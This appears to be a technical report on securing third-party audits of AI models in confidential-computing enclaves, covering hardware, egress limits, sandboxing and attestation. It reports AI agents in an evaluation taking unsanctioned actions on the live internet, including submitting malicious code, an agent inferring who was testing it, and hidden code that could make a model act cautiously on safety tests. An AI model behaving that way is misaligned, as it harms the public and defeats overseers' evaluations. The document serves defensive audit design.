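Nertney and Mandakolathur list restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as protections against physical attacks. They stress that custody begins before the server is first switched on. Hardware often crosses several countries on its way to a data centre, and the customer needs a way to detect tampering along the route. How much of this protection an audit needs depends on the attacker named in the agreement.

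ANSSI concludes that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own. It asks providers to make the whole trusted computing base (everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold) open to remote attestation. Blackwell's Fabric Manager does not meet that standard.

### How much GPU memory does an audit need?

Pour Demain's experiment with GLM-5.1 gives a convenient example. The memory that its 744 billion parameters occupy depends on their precision, meaning how many bytes store each number:

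744 billion × 2 bytes = 1,488 GB

744 billion × 1 byte = 744 GB

Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total (141 GB each), which is too little for the two-byte version. The one-byte version would fit and leave 384 GB for the model's working data, including the text it is processing and any internal activity the auditor records.

McCann-Sayles and Verma do not state which precision the test used. It was probably one byte, because of this arithmetic and because AlphaNeural's *GLM 5* reproduces instructions for running a one-byte version of the closely related GLM-5 across eight GPUs. The testers could have kept part of a two-byte model in the processor's memory, but that would have sent large amounts of data through the bounce buffer and made the model very slow.

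Eight B300s, at 288 GB each, hold 2,304 GB. This is enough for GLM-5.1 at two bytes per parameter, but a model with three trillion parameters would not fit even at one byte. The agreement should specify the precision in advance, because converting a model from two bytes to one changes its weights and hash, and possibly its behaviour.

### What confidential mode costs

Estimates of the slowdown range from about 1% to more than 100%. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) put it below 7% for most typical queries, and figures of this size have become common in descriptions of the technology. Trask and colleagues give "less than 5%" for their double-blind system, but they take the number from a 2023 NVIDIA post and do not report a measurement of their own. Later tests vary much more:

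| Test | Set-up | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200; Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | 35–63% less output per second |
| Yin and Wang | One B300; several models | 13–27% less output per second in most serving tests, but about 1% less with a capped request rate |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s; Kimi K2.6 on vLLM, a widely used program for running models | 49–118% longer wait between tokens |
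| NVIDIA | B300 server; Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, on software adapted to confidential mode | 1–7.5% less output per second |

These results are compatible because the slowdown comes mainly from communication between the processor and the GPU. Every transfer adds a fixed delay, however small the transfer. This delay matters little when the GPU does a lot of calculation between transfers, but it adds up when the GPU handles a single short request. In Verma and Drean's tests on eight B300s, the wait between tokens rose by 118% for one short request at a time, but by only 49% for 32 long ones together. They also found that the loss on a single H200 fell from 8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 1% for a 70-billion one, because larger models do more calculation per transfer.

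That 8% is far below the 35–63% that Schambach and colleagues measured for the same model on the same type of GPU. Their short prompts and small batches probably explain part of the difference, and their software versions may too. NVIDIA has an interest in reporting low figures, and its test used software patches that an auditor's own tools may lack. Most of the B300 results also come from single runs. The safest way to plan an audit is to time a sample of the test on the machine that will run it.

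Auditors can limit the slowdown from confidential mode by choosing how they run a test. They can run a benchmark with thousands of independent questions in large batches, which suits confidential mode. They can't batch the steps of a long conversation with one AI agent, because each step depends on the last. The slowdown for fine-tuning falls between these two cases. Verma and Drean measured an 18–21% loss of speed when they updated all of a model's weights and 30–32% when they trained only a small add-on.

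Splitting a model across more GPUs than necessary also increases the slowdown from confidential mode. With a single request, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its ordinary speed on four B300s but only 46% on eight. In confidential mode, Blackwell loses a feature that lets the switches add up results from the GPUs, because the switches are outside the trusted area and cannot read the data. Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs, but this is not the main reason for the slowdown, since Hopper's unencrypted links have roughly the same delay per exchange.

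Some of the lost speed is easy to recover. vLLM normally overlaps its transfers, but confidential mode forces them to run one at a time. Yin and Wang turned off the overlap with one setting and recovered 57% of the lost speed on a B300. They also cut the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by changing how the weights enter the GPU. Without that change, loading GLM-5.1's 744 GB would take nearly an hour, although several GPUs can load in parallel. Attestation adds little by comparison, at about 1.2 seconds per check in tests by Schambach and colleagues.

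### Why looking inside the model is slower

The GLM-5.1 experiment is the most relevant test for auditors who want more than questions and answers. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that records a model's internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma summarise the overhead for GLM-5.1 as 33–38%, but their breakdown combines two models. The times in seconds belong to a model they do not name, and they give GLM-5.1's results only as percentages:

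| Configuration | Ordinary mode, unnamed model | Confidential mode, unnamed model | Added time, unnamed model | Added time, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Stock vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vllm-lens hooks, without CUDA Graphs | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The processor normally sends the GPU hundreds of separate instructions to produce one token. With CUDA Graphs, vLLM records these instructions once and then replays them with a single command per token, so little data has to cross the encrypted link.

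The interpretability tool, vllm-lens, can't use these recordings. It relies on hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy out the model's activations as each layer runs. A replayed recording skips the Python code, so vllm-lens has to switch CUDA Graphs off and have the processor send every instruction separately. Confidential mode then adds a delay to each instruction. The hooks themselves add little time, since stock vLLM with the recordings off is almost as slow as vllm-lens (middle row of the table).

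The percentages understate the slowdown an auditor would experience. With hooks and confidential mode together, the unnamed model took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times the 0.445 seconds of an ordinary stock run. Most of the increase is unrelated to encryption, since turning off CUDA Graphs had already raised the time to 1.589 seconds in ordinary mode. An auditor would face that delay even on an unprotected machine, so the slow inspection of a model's internals is a weak argument against using an enclave.

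Researchers disagree about how much of the slowdown comes from sending individual instructions to the GPU. Verma and Drean found that sending one instruction took 3.5 times as long in confidential mode on a B300, and that switching off CUDA Graphs added 25–35 percentage points to the overhead. Yin and Wang, also using a B300, found that switching off CUDA Graphs slowed ordinary and confidential mode equally. They traced almost all of the confidential-mode slowdown in their test to 1,138 small data copies, each of which took 44 times as long as in ordinary mode. Both teams locate the problem on the link between processor and GPU, but they used different models and software, and the transfers that cause the most delay probably depend on the set-up.

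McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recordings only for the layers under examination, but leave this for future work. Until someone builds it, an auditor who plans to study a model's internals should allow several times the computing time of an ordinary test, or record activations for only a sample of the questions.

### The hardware list

The following list would suit an audit in a jointly controlled enclave. The auditor should obtain the proof before sending any questions, and the provider should obtain it before sending any weights.

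| Component | Purpose | Proof to request |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps out the host | Fresh signed report showing that the feature is on and the firmware meets an agreed minimum version |
| GPU with confidential mode | Protects the weights and questions while the model runs, and encrypts traffic to the processor | Signed report from every GPU, with firmware and driver versions that match NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* |
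| Links between GPUs | Keep partial results private when a model needs several GPUs | On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode and sole use of the GPUs and switches; on Blackwell, link encryption switched on and the operator's signed statement about Fabric Manager |
| Network between servers, if used | Carries data when the model exceeds one server | Evidence that encryption begins and ends inside checked enclaves |
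| Root of trust and secure start-up | Shows that the chips are genuine and started with approved firmware | Certificates that lead back to the manufacturers, and a record of the software loaded at start-up |
| Hardware security modules | Hold the keys to the weights and questions until the machine passes its checks | The rules for releasing each key, a log of releases and the names of the administrators |
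| Sufficient GPU memory | Holds the model at the agreed precision, with room for working data | Parameter count, bytes per parameter and a timed trial run; a provider that keeps its model's size secret can supply only the trial run |
| Physical custody | Prevents tampering and attacks that require access to the machine | Delivery and seal records, a list of authorised technicians and the entry log for the audit period |

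## Minimum software: isolation, access and outgoing data

The hardware keeps outsiders from reading the data in an enclave, but the enclave's software controls where the data go. A program inside a genuine enclave could send the test questions to the provider over an ordinary network connection. The parties therefore have to agree on every layer of software, from the first code that runs at start-up to the program that releases the results.

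### Start-up and the operating system

Trask and colleagues list the layers in their Gemini pilot: the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the program that starts all the others, the software that runs packaged applications, and the application itself. A weakness in any layer can compromise the whole enclave. In a measured start-up, each layer hashes the next before handing over control, so the hardware's signed report covers them all. Reproducible builds let the auditor match those hashes to source code it can read.

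The operating system should do as little as possible. Trask and colleagues recommend disabling the keyboard, mouse, screen and remote login, and removing or tightly restricting any function that sends messages out. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes enclaves that also disable debugging features, which could let someone watch or alter a running program. In those enclaves, even the operating system's kernel cannot read the protected memory. But a confidential virtual machine has its own kernel inside the enclave, and there is good reason to keep that kernel small because it can read everything there.

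Without debugging tools, the auditor loses the usual ways to look inside a running model, so the approved software needs to include a replacement. Nobody can log in to repair a failed run, so the parties would have to shut down the enclave, correct the software and check the new hashes. They should therefore rehearse the test with a dummy model first.

### A sandbox around the model

An enclave does not restrict a program running inside it. Many evaluations let the model run code and use tools, so the model also needs a sandbox, a restricted space where a program can reach only the files and connections its task requires. The auditor's test code should run in a separate sandbox, because a model that could read the test code might find the answers there.

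A sandbox can reveal information to the agent inside it even if the agent never escapes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in April 2026 that it had placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model that learns this much might realise it is being tested and behave differently. An auditor should therefore remove names, old files and unnecessary credentials before the test begins.

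More capable models should have stronger sandboxes. AISI has published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents can break out of containers, a common type of sandbox. OpenAI has built offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack those environments and found weaknesses in the virtual machines, the barriers to the internet and the separation between tasks. An audit of a very capable model should have several layers of isolation, so that one flaw does not expose the whole system.

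### Roles, credentials and approvals

If one administrator could approve the test code, run it and release its output, the other party would have to trust that administrator completely. The software should give each side only the permissions it needs. The provider can upload the weights and the inference code, which runs the model, while the auditor can upload the questions and the test code. Whoever hosts the enclave can still switch it off, so a provider that hosts it could stop a test that was going badly. The log should record every shutdown, and the agreement should require an explanation.

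Credentials should expire quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke. If a login token lasts one hour, a thief who copies it on Monday can't use it on Tuesday. Expiry also removes an auditor's access after its contract ends.

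Under two-party approval, the enclave runs code only after both the provider and the auditor approve it. In the Gemini pilot, software called PySyft handled the submission, approval and execution of each side's confidential code, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Each party can first share a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code without seeing the real one. Both then upload their files, review each other's code and send their approvals to the enclave, which runs the code and releases the result to whichever party they chose.

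Each approval should apply to the hash of one exact version of the code, because otherwise someone could change the code after the review. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute could each approve or deny every computation. The process is slow, though. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind evaluations more than computing costs do.

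### A trusted clock and a clean end

A virtual machine normally gets the time from its host. A dishonest host operator could turn the clock back so that an expired credential worked again, or so that a late log entry appeared to predate the results. Recent processors with confidential computing can give the enclave a counter that the host cannot alter, but the counter measures only elapsed time, not the date.

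The enclave can get the date from an outside time server that signs its replies. The enclave sends a nonce, and the server returns the nonce and the current time in one signed message. If the counter shows that the exchange took two seconds, the enclave can determine the time to within two seconds, even if the host delayed the message. Using two or more servers makes it harder for one server to give the enclave a false time.

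At the end of the test, the operator shuts the enclave down, which destroys the keys to its memory and disk. The parties must save the results and the log first, because the shutdown would destroy those too. If their agreement requires them to keep the tested model for disputes, they also need an encrypted copy of it outside the enclave.

An auditor can check that the approved software had no function for making extra copies of the auditor's questions, and that the record of outgoing data shows no unexpected transfer. The auditor still cannot prove that no other copy exists.

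### Running code that the other side cannot read

Two-party approval is easy when both sides can read all the code. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the "Millionaires' Problem", in which two people want to know who has more money without revealing their balances. The two people agree on a short open-source program, check that the enclave has loaded it, and enter their balances. They learn only who is richer.

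An AI evaluation is harder because the code may be secret. The provider's inference code can reveal the model's design, and the auditor's code can reveal how it scores answers. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators' independence or results can be difficult to trust if the evaluators lack adequate privacy. Each side may therefore be asked to approve code it cannot fully read.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that secret programs consist of ordinary operations. A model's inference code might multiply two tables of numbers, add a third and pass the result to the next layer. The provider may need to hide the order of these steps, but not the fact that it uses addition and multiplication. The parties can therefore agree on an allowlist of harmless operations from public libraries such as PyTorch. The provider redacts its secret passages, and a tool inside the enclave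 checks that they use only operations on the list. The auditor sees the rest of the code and a signed statement that the hidden passages passed the check. If no permitted operation can open a network connection or write to a place that data can leave from, the hidden code can't send the questions out by itself. The auditor can hide parts of its test code in the same way.

This depends on the check being thorough. Python lets a program change what a familiar function name refers to, so the tool has to confirm that "add" still refers to the library's own addition function. A permitted function could also contain a bug. Some production code does not fit the method. In the Gemini pilot, replacing every proprietary component would have taken too much engineering, so some code remained outside the allowlist.

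An allowlist also can't show that hidden code does what its owner claims. A provider's hidden code could use simple arithmetic to make a model respond more cautiously to questions that resemble a safety test. An auditor's hidden code could use permitted operations to convert part of the weights into numbers that look like test scores. That code wouldn't need network access, because the approved program would send the "scores" to the auditor. The allowlist therefore needs a separate control on outgoing data.

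### Controlling what leaves

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes two components. An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface would give auditors a standard way to obtain signals from inside a model without exposing its raw weights, and a governed egress pipeline would limit how much anyone could extract through those signals. The paper mainly addresses problems that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a provider has not fully removed.

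Pour Demain's white paper contains a similar design, which McCann-Sayles and Verma summarise. It would allow four kinds of inspection:

- Activation capture copies out the model's activations.
- Representation steering alters the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes.
- Expert-routing analysis records which of a model's specialised sub-networks handle each token.
- Input gradients measure how strongly a small change to each part of the question would affect the answer.

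Pour Demain has since demonstrated its access controls as well, though a standard interface that several providers accept would still need its own testing.

A request for activations could pass through such a system as follows:

1. The auditor's program asks for a named signal, such as the activations of layer 40 on 200 questions.
2. The interface checks that the agreement allows this request, and then computes the result.
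3. A filter puts the result in a fixed format and rounds the numbers, which leaves less room for hidden data.
4. A gate subtracts the size of the result from the auditor's remaining allowance, and blocks the transfer if the allowance is too small.
5. The system encrypts the result for the auditor and records the release in the log.

The gate should be simpler than the software it controls. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, recommends separating high-performance hardware from small, security-critical devices that hash, compare and control the flow of information. It also uses network taps, which copy passing traffic, as the default way to collect evidence. In an audit, a tap outside the enclave could count the outgoing bytes without being able to read them. The provider could then check the limit without relying on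 the enclave's own count.

The parties also have to decide who reviews unusual releases. The provider can't do this without seeing the auditor's results and perhaps its questions. Automatic rules inside the enclave avoid the problem for routine releases, and a neutral reviewer could handle the rest.

### What fits in ten megabytes?

An example with invented numbers shows how strict a limit might be. Suppose the auditor asks 1,000 questions, the model answers each with 500 tokens, and the provider lets 10 MB leave the enclave. At about four bytes per token, the text of the answers takes 2 MB, which leaves 8 MB for everything else.

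Suppose the model has 80 layers, each producing 8,000 activations per token, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each activation or probability takes two bytes. In a list of the five most likely tokens, each entry also needs four bytes to identify the token.

| Signal | Size per token of the answer | Size for all 500,000 tokens | Number of tokens that fit in 8 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score computed inside the enclave | 2 bytes | 1 MB | All |
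| Five likeliest next tokens, with probabilities | 30 bytes | 15 MB | About 267,000 |
| Activations from one layer | 16,000 bytes | 8 GB | 500 |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 200,000 bytes | 100 GB | 40 |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.28 MB | 640 GB | 6 |

The 10 MB limit is very effective against theft of the full weights. If the weights occupy 700 GB, an auditor would have to run the test 70,000 times to steal them, even if every output contained nothing else. Without a limit, the activations from all layers would take up 640 GB, and malicious test code could output most of the model's weights instead. The count has to cover all of an auditor's tests, because otherwise the auditor could get a new allowance by starting another test.

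The limit also makes some trade secrets harder to extract. The model calculates its 100,000 token scores from the last layer's 8,000 activations using a fixed linear formula, so the scores can vary in only about 8,000 independent ways. An auditor could discover this number, the model's width, by collecting the scores of slightly more than 8,000 tokens at slightly more than 8,000 positions. Such a table takes up at least

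8,000 × 8,000 × 2 bytes = 128 MB,

which is 16 times the available space. With 8 MB, the auditor could fill only a 2,000 by 2,000 table and learn that the width is at least about 2,000.

But a single activation record from one layer would reveal the width immediately, because the auditor could count its 8,000 entries. A byte limit restricts the amount of information, but even a small amount can be valuable. An encryption key can fit in 32 bytes, and a useful training trick might fit in a sentence. The provider has to protect secrets like these by restricting which signals the auditor can request.

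Data going to the provider need a much lower limit. At 200 bytes per question, the whole test is only 200 KB and would fit in 2% of the allowance that protects the weights. The provider should receive little more than a notice that the test has finished, at least until the auditor decides to share its findings.

The auditor mainly loses the freedom to explore. Suppose it wants to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the activations, such as a sign that the model recognises a test. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access partly because models can recognise a test without mentioning it in their chain of thought. With 8 MB, the auditor can export activations for 500 tokens, or one from every second answer. A probe with 8,000 adjustable numbers could easily learn chance patterns from so few examples.

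The auditor could instead train the probe inside the enclave on all 500,000 tokens and export one score for each, which uses only 1 MB. This is the better default, although the auditor must know in advance roughly what to look for. An unexpected result might require new code and another approval, so the agreement should reserve some time and part of the data allowance for follow-up work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that scrutiny, security and efficiency can conflict. In this example, a larger allowance would help the auditor but weaken the provider's protection.

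### The July 2026 incident at the UK institute

The model under test can also cause harm through an open connection, even if both parties are honest. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents acted against real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

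The institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm, partly because a human maintainer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted to an open-source project.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the providers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do at full capability. The agents had therefore not broken out of their sandbox. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring. A monitor designed for this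 evaluation might have caught it sooner.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the figure of 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often other tests would go wrong. It is still strong evidence that an auditor needs to control outgoing traffic to protect the public as well as the provider.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that it had made three changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre:

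- Evaluations have tighter controls on internet access. In August the institute had said that it would treat such access as something staff must justify, and no longer as a default.
- Monitoring follows each evaluation as it runs. The August plan was for a system that could flag or block actions outside the agreed scope.
- The institute has reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. It had found that some of the July tasks contained errors that led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules.

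AISI could then resume most of its evaluations, though it called these changes a first phase and said that work remained.

The Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers the same kind of testing, in which agents can run code, use tools or reach networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also advises them to rehearse an emergency shutdown, make sure operators can isolate systems, and use lessons from incidents to improve later tests.

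The guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is a useful addition to the British findings, in which AISI listed the lack of an explicit instruction to stay within bounds as a contributing factor in the incident. Adding that instruction is sensible, but an agent can ignore it, while a blocked connection works whether or not the agent cooperates. But the ASD wrote its guidance to contain agents, so an audit that followed it would still need separate protection for the weights and the test questions.

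Live monitoring is also harder in a double-blind evaluation, because anyone who watches the agent's full transcript will see the test questions. The provider's staff therefore can't do it. The monitor could run inside the enclave and send out only short alerts from a fixed list, such as "blocked connection" or "task outside scope". The enclave's host could then switch it off without reading the transcript.

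### The software list

Before uploading anything secret for an audit in a jointly controlled enclave, both sides should check every item below except the proof of wiping, which can come only at the end.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Proof to request |
|---|---|---|
| Measured start-up | Someone replaces a layer of software before the test | Signed hardware report covering every layer, with hashes that match the approved versions |
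| Reduced operating system | An administrator logs in, reads data or changes code | Source code and settings showing that remote login, debugging and unnecessary network functions are off |
| Separate sandboxes for the model and the test code | The model reads the answers, learns who is testing it or reaches other systems | Configuration files and results of recent attempts to break out |
| Separate roles | One person approves, runs and releases the same code | List of permissions for each role, and a failed trial of a forbidden action |
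| Short-lived credentials | A stolen or forgotten login continues to work | Expiry times and a demonstration that revocation works |
| Two-party approval | One side runs code that the other has not accepted | Both signatures on the hash of the exact code |
| Allowlist for hidden code | Redacted code opens a connection or writes data to an exit | The list itself, the checker's source code, its signed result and a statement of any code it did not cover |
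| Trusted clock | The host revives expired credentials or falsifies the order of events | Signed replies from outside time servers, each with a fresh nonce |
| Egress gate with a byte limit | Weights or questions leave disguised as results | Permitted signals and formats, a separate limit for each recipient and an independent count of outgoing bytes |
| Live monitoring and emergency stop | An agent acts outside the test for hours or days before anyone notices | Record of a rehearsal, including the time from alert to shutdown |
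| Wiping at the end | Secrets remain on the machine after the audit | Approved shutdown code, a record that the enclave stopped and confirmation that the parties revoked any external keys |

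## Checking the machine before sending secrets

Many of the proofs in the hardware and software lists rely on remote attestation, so both sides need to know how to check the hardware's signed report.

The usual names for the participants come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the machine under examination the attester. The verifier compares the machine's evidence with expected values and produces a result. The relying party uses that result to decide whether to trust the machine. In an audit, the enclave is the attester, and the provider and the auditor are both relying parties because each is about to hand over a secret. The chip maker usually acts as an endorser, vouching for the hardware.

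The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to run its own verifier. If someone else runs it, the evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "passport model", the machine sends its evidence to the verifier and then sends the auditor only the signed result. In the "background-check model", the machine sends its evidence to the auditor, who forwards it to the verifier. The background-check model suits an audit better because the auditor can keep the original evidence and have someone else check it later.

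### From start-up to release

AMD's SEV-SNP is a convenient example because Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe every stage of its attestation. (They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this market.) A complete check goes as follows:

1. The host loads the enclave's first software into protected memory. A small security processor inside the chip hashes each page, or block, of that memory.
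2. The security processor combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
3. The software starts. If the design has further layers, each layer hashes the next before starting it.
4. The auditor sends a nonce.
5. The enclave passes the nonce to the security processor through an encrypted channel that the host can't read or alter. The processor puts the nonce, the measurement and the firmware versions into a report and signs it.
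6. The auditor checks the signature and follows the certificates back to AMD's root key. It also checks that AMD has not revoked any of them.
7. The auditor compares the nonce, firmware versions and measurement with the values it expects.
8. If everything matches, the auditor releases the questions. The provider makes the same checks with its own nonce before releasing the weights.

The auditor should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate. If it downloaded a new copy for each check, an attacker on the network could substitute a fake root and a matching set of fake certificates.

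In step 2, the security processor updates the measurement after each page:

Dₙ = SHA-384(Dₙ₋₁, hash of page n, address, type, permissions),

where Dₙ is the value after n pages. Each value depends on the one before it, so the final measurement changes if anyone alters a byte, loads the pages in a different order or puts one at a different address.

The GPUs need their own checks, which Schambach and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU signs a report with a key it created at start-up. A permanent key inside the GPU certifies that start-up key. The verifier uses NVIDIA's online service to check whether any certificate has been revoked, downloads the expected measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.

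A server with eight GPUs therefore produces eight GPU reports as well as the processor's own report. The auditor has to know that they all come from the same machine. Secret Network, a blockchain project, links the two kinds of report by including the nonce from its GPU check in the processor's report.

### Turning a number into a program

An auditor can learn very little from a measurement alone. If the value is 9b2f…c3 on both Monday and Tuesday, the enclave loaded the same software both times, but that software might send the questions straight to the provider. The measurement becomes useful once someone builds the approved source code and gets the same value.

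This requires a reproducible build. Asad and colleagues give three common reasons why a build fails to reproduce: a compiler that produces slightly different output each time, a component with no fixed version, and a timestamp inside a file. The expected measurement also depends on the machine's settings. A tool called sev-snp-measure can calculate it in advance, but only if given details such as the number of virtual processors the machine will have.

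Not everyone has to repeat the build. Trask and colleagues point out that all honest builders will get the same value, so a single person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substitution. An auditor with few engineers could rely on another organisation to repeat the build, preferably one the provider did not choose. If the provider keeps its inference code secret from the auditor, a third party under a confidentiality agreement could rebuild it instead.

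Somebody still has to read the source code, because a harmful program can also be reproducible. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, too many to review for one audit. This is another reason to keep the enclave's software small and to use components that many people have already examined.

### The layers that stay closed

Only the chip maker can rebuild the processor's microcode, which controls how the processor carries out instructions, and the firmware of its security processor, so the auditor has to trust AMD or Intel for these lowest layers. It also has to trust NVIDIA for the GPU, because NVIDIA's own service supplies the expected GPU measurements.

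Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable for processors. The auditor already has to trust the same company, because it signs the attestation reports. Every customer also gets the same firmware, which makes it hard for an operator to use the firmware against one particular audit. The firmware's version numbers help determine the key that signs the report, which should prevent a machine from reporting a false version. But an attack published in 2026, described below, makes it possible to report a false version on one generation of AMD chips.

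It would help if chipmakers published more of their security firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that AMD published part of its firmware in 2023, and that a researcher then found several flaws in it, including typographical errors and poor checks on incoming data.

The trusted computing base also includes people and procedures. According to Asad and colleagues, a user of SEV-SNP trusts AMD to manufacture the chips honestly and guard its root keys. The user also trusts the company that houses the server not to attack the hardware, even though the design treats that company's software as hostile. This assumption is awkward for an audit because the same company usually controls both the hardware and the software.

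### Reading one report

AMD's attestation report is about one kilobyte long. The table shows the main fields of version 5, with invented and shortened values for a machine that passes. A real version field combines the version numbers of several firmware components, but the example uses just one.

| Field | Example value | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNATURE | Valid | The certificates lead to the auditor's own copy of AMD's root, and AMD has not revoked them |
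| CHIP_ID | a41e…07 | This chip is on the list that the parties agreed |
| REPORT_DATA | 5d80…1f | The value equals the hash of the auditor's nonce and the enclave's public key |
| MEASUREMENT | 9b2f…c3 | An independent build gave the same value |
| POLICY | Debugging off, migration agent off | The settings match the agreement |
| VMPL | 0 | The request came from the expected privilege level inside the enclave |
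| CURRENT_TCB | 12 | The firmware now running is recent enough |
| REPORTED_TCB | 11 | The firmware version behind the signing key meets the agreed minimum |
| COMMITTED_TCB | 11 | The operator can't go back to a version below the minimum |
| PLATFORM_INFO | Ciphertext hiding on, memory check complete | The machine has the agreed protections |
| CURRENT_MIT_VECTOR | Three fixes active | The list includes every fix that the agreement requires |

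The auditor should verify the signature first, because until then the other fields could be made up. The REPORT_DATA field holds 64 bytes that the enclave chooses. Putting a hash of the public key and the nonce there ties the auditor's connection to this enclave.

The sample policy in Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* forbids debugging and the use of migration agents, which help move a running enclave to another machine. Ciphertext hiding prevents the host's software from reading even the encrypted contents of memory, where patterns can reveal secrets.

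The three firmware fields can differ for a while after an update, because AMD needs time to issue new certificates. This machine runs version 12, but its signing key still belongs to version 11. If the agreed minimum is 11, the report passes. If the minimum is 12, the auditor should wait until the operator has completed the update, because the operator could otherwise return to version 11 after the check.

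### Four failures and their signs

The first failure is a reused nonce. Suppose a fault in the auditor's software makes it send the same nonce on Monday and Thursday. The operator could then answer Thursday's request with Monday's report, and it would pass. The only sign would be a repeated number in the auditor's own records. The software should keep a list of the nonces it has used and refuse to send one twice. Even a fresh nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that the information in a report may be much older than its signature. A measurement, for example, describes a launch that may have happened weeks earlier.

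If the firmware is outdated, its reported version will be below the minimum, for example 9 when the agreement requires 11. Cloud companies install updates at different times. When enclaive, a confidential-computing company, compared their reports, Azure and Google Cloud had microcode version 219 and AWS had 220. Whether a one-version difference matters depends on what the update fixed. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists, for each processor family and known flaw, what an operator must do to regain trusted status. The auditor should set its minimum from such lists shortly before the test, because a minimum from the date of the contract may be too low by then.

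If a measurement matches none of the approved builds, the cause may be harmless, such as an operator giving the machine 64 virtual processors instead of 32, or somebody may have changed the software. The auditor can't tell which from the hash, so it should withhold its questions until someone can reproduce the measurement from source code and settings that both sides accept.

AMD lets the enclave's owner sign the expected measurement beforehand, and the chip will not start software with any other measurement. A verifier can then accept every launch that the owner's key authorised, without keeping a list of measurements. That is convenient for an ordinary cloud customer but risky in an audit, because a provider with the key could authorise software that the auditor has never seen.

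The last failure occurs when the operator being checked also runs the verification service. An auditor can recognize this when it receives a result such as "passed", signed by the operator, but never sees the chip's own report. The Gemini pilot had a version of this weakness, since Google's services signed and verified the report.

An auditor can make the same mistake by following ordinary instructions. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* tells customers to log in to the machine, then generate a random nonce and run the checking program there. If the check succeeds, the program prints a message that the key signed the report. This procedure is reasonable for a customer trying out the feature, but a machine set up to deceive the auditor could print the same message. The listed commands also don't compare the measurement with an expected value. A remote auditor should send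 its own nonce, obtain the original report and check it on its own computer.

### What a valid report cannot show

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software, but it doesn't show whether the approved code contains an accidental flaw or a deliberate back door. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that assess funding applications. Attestation can show that the approved model processed the original application with the right scoring rules, but not that it made a good decision. Likewise, a poorly designed safety test will produce a poor result even in a correctly attested enclave.

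AMD's launch measurement covers the initial firmware, the kernel, a small starting file system, the start-up options and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover files the enclave later reads from disk, programs it downloads or changes that occur while it runs. Model weights are normally loaded after launch, so identifying the model requires a separate check.

An attacker may be able to exploit these omissions. Shen and Qin cite 2025 research by Takekoshi and colleagues, who found that the measurement left out certain tables that the host supplies to describe the machine. A malicious host could use these tables to run its own code in the enclave's kernel without changing the measurement.

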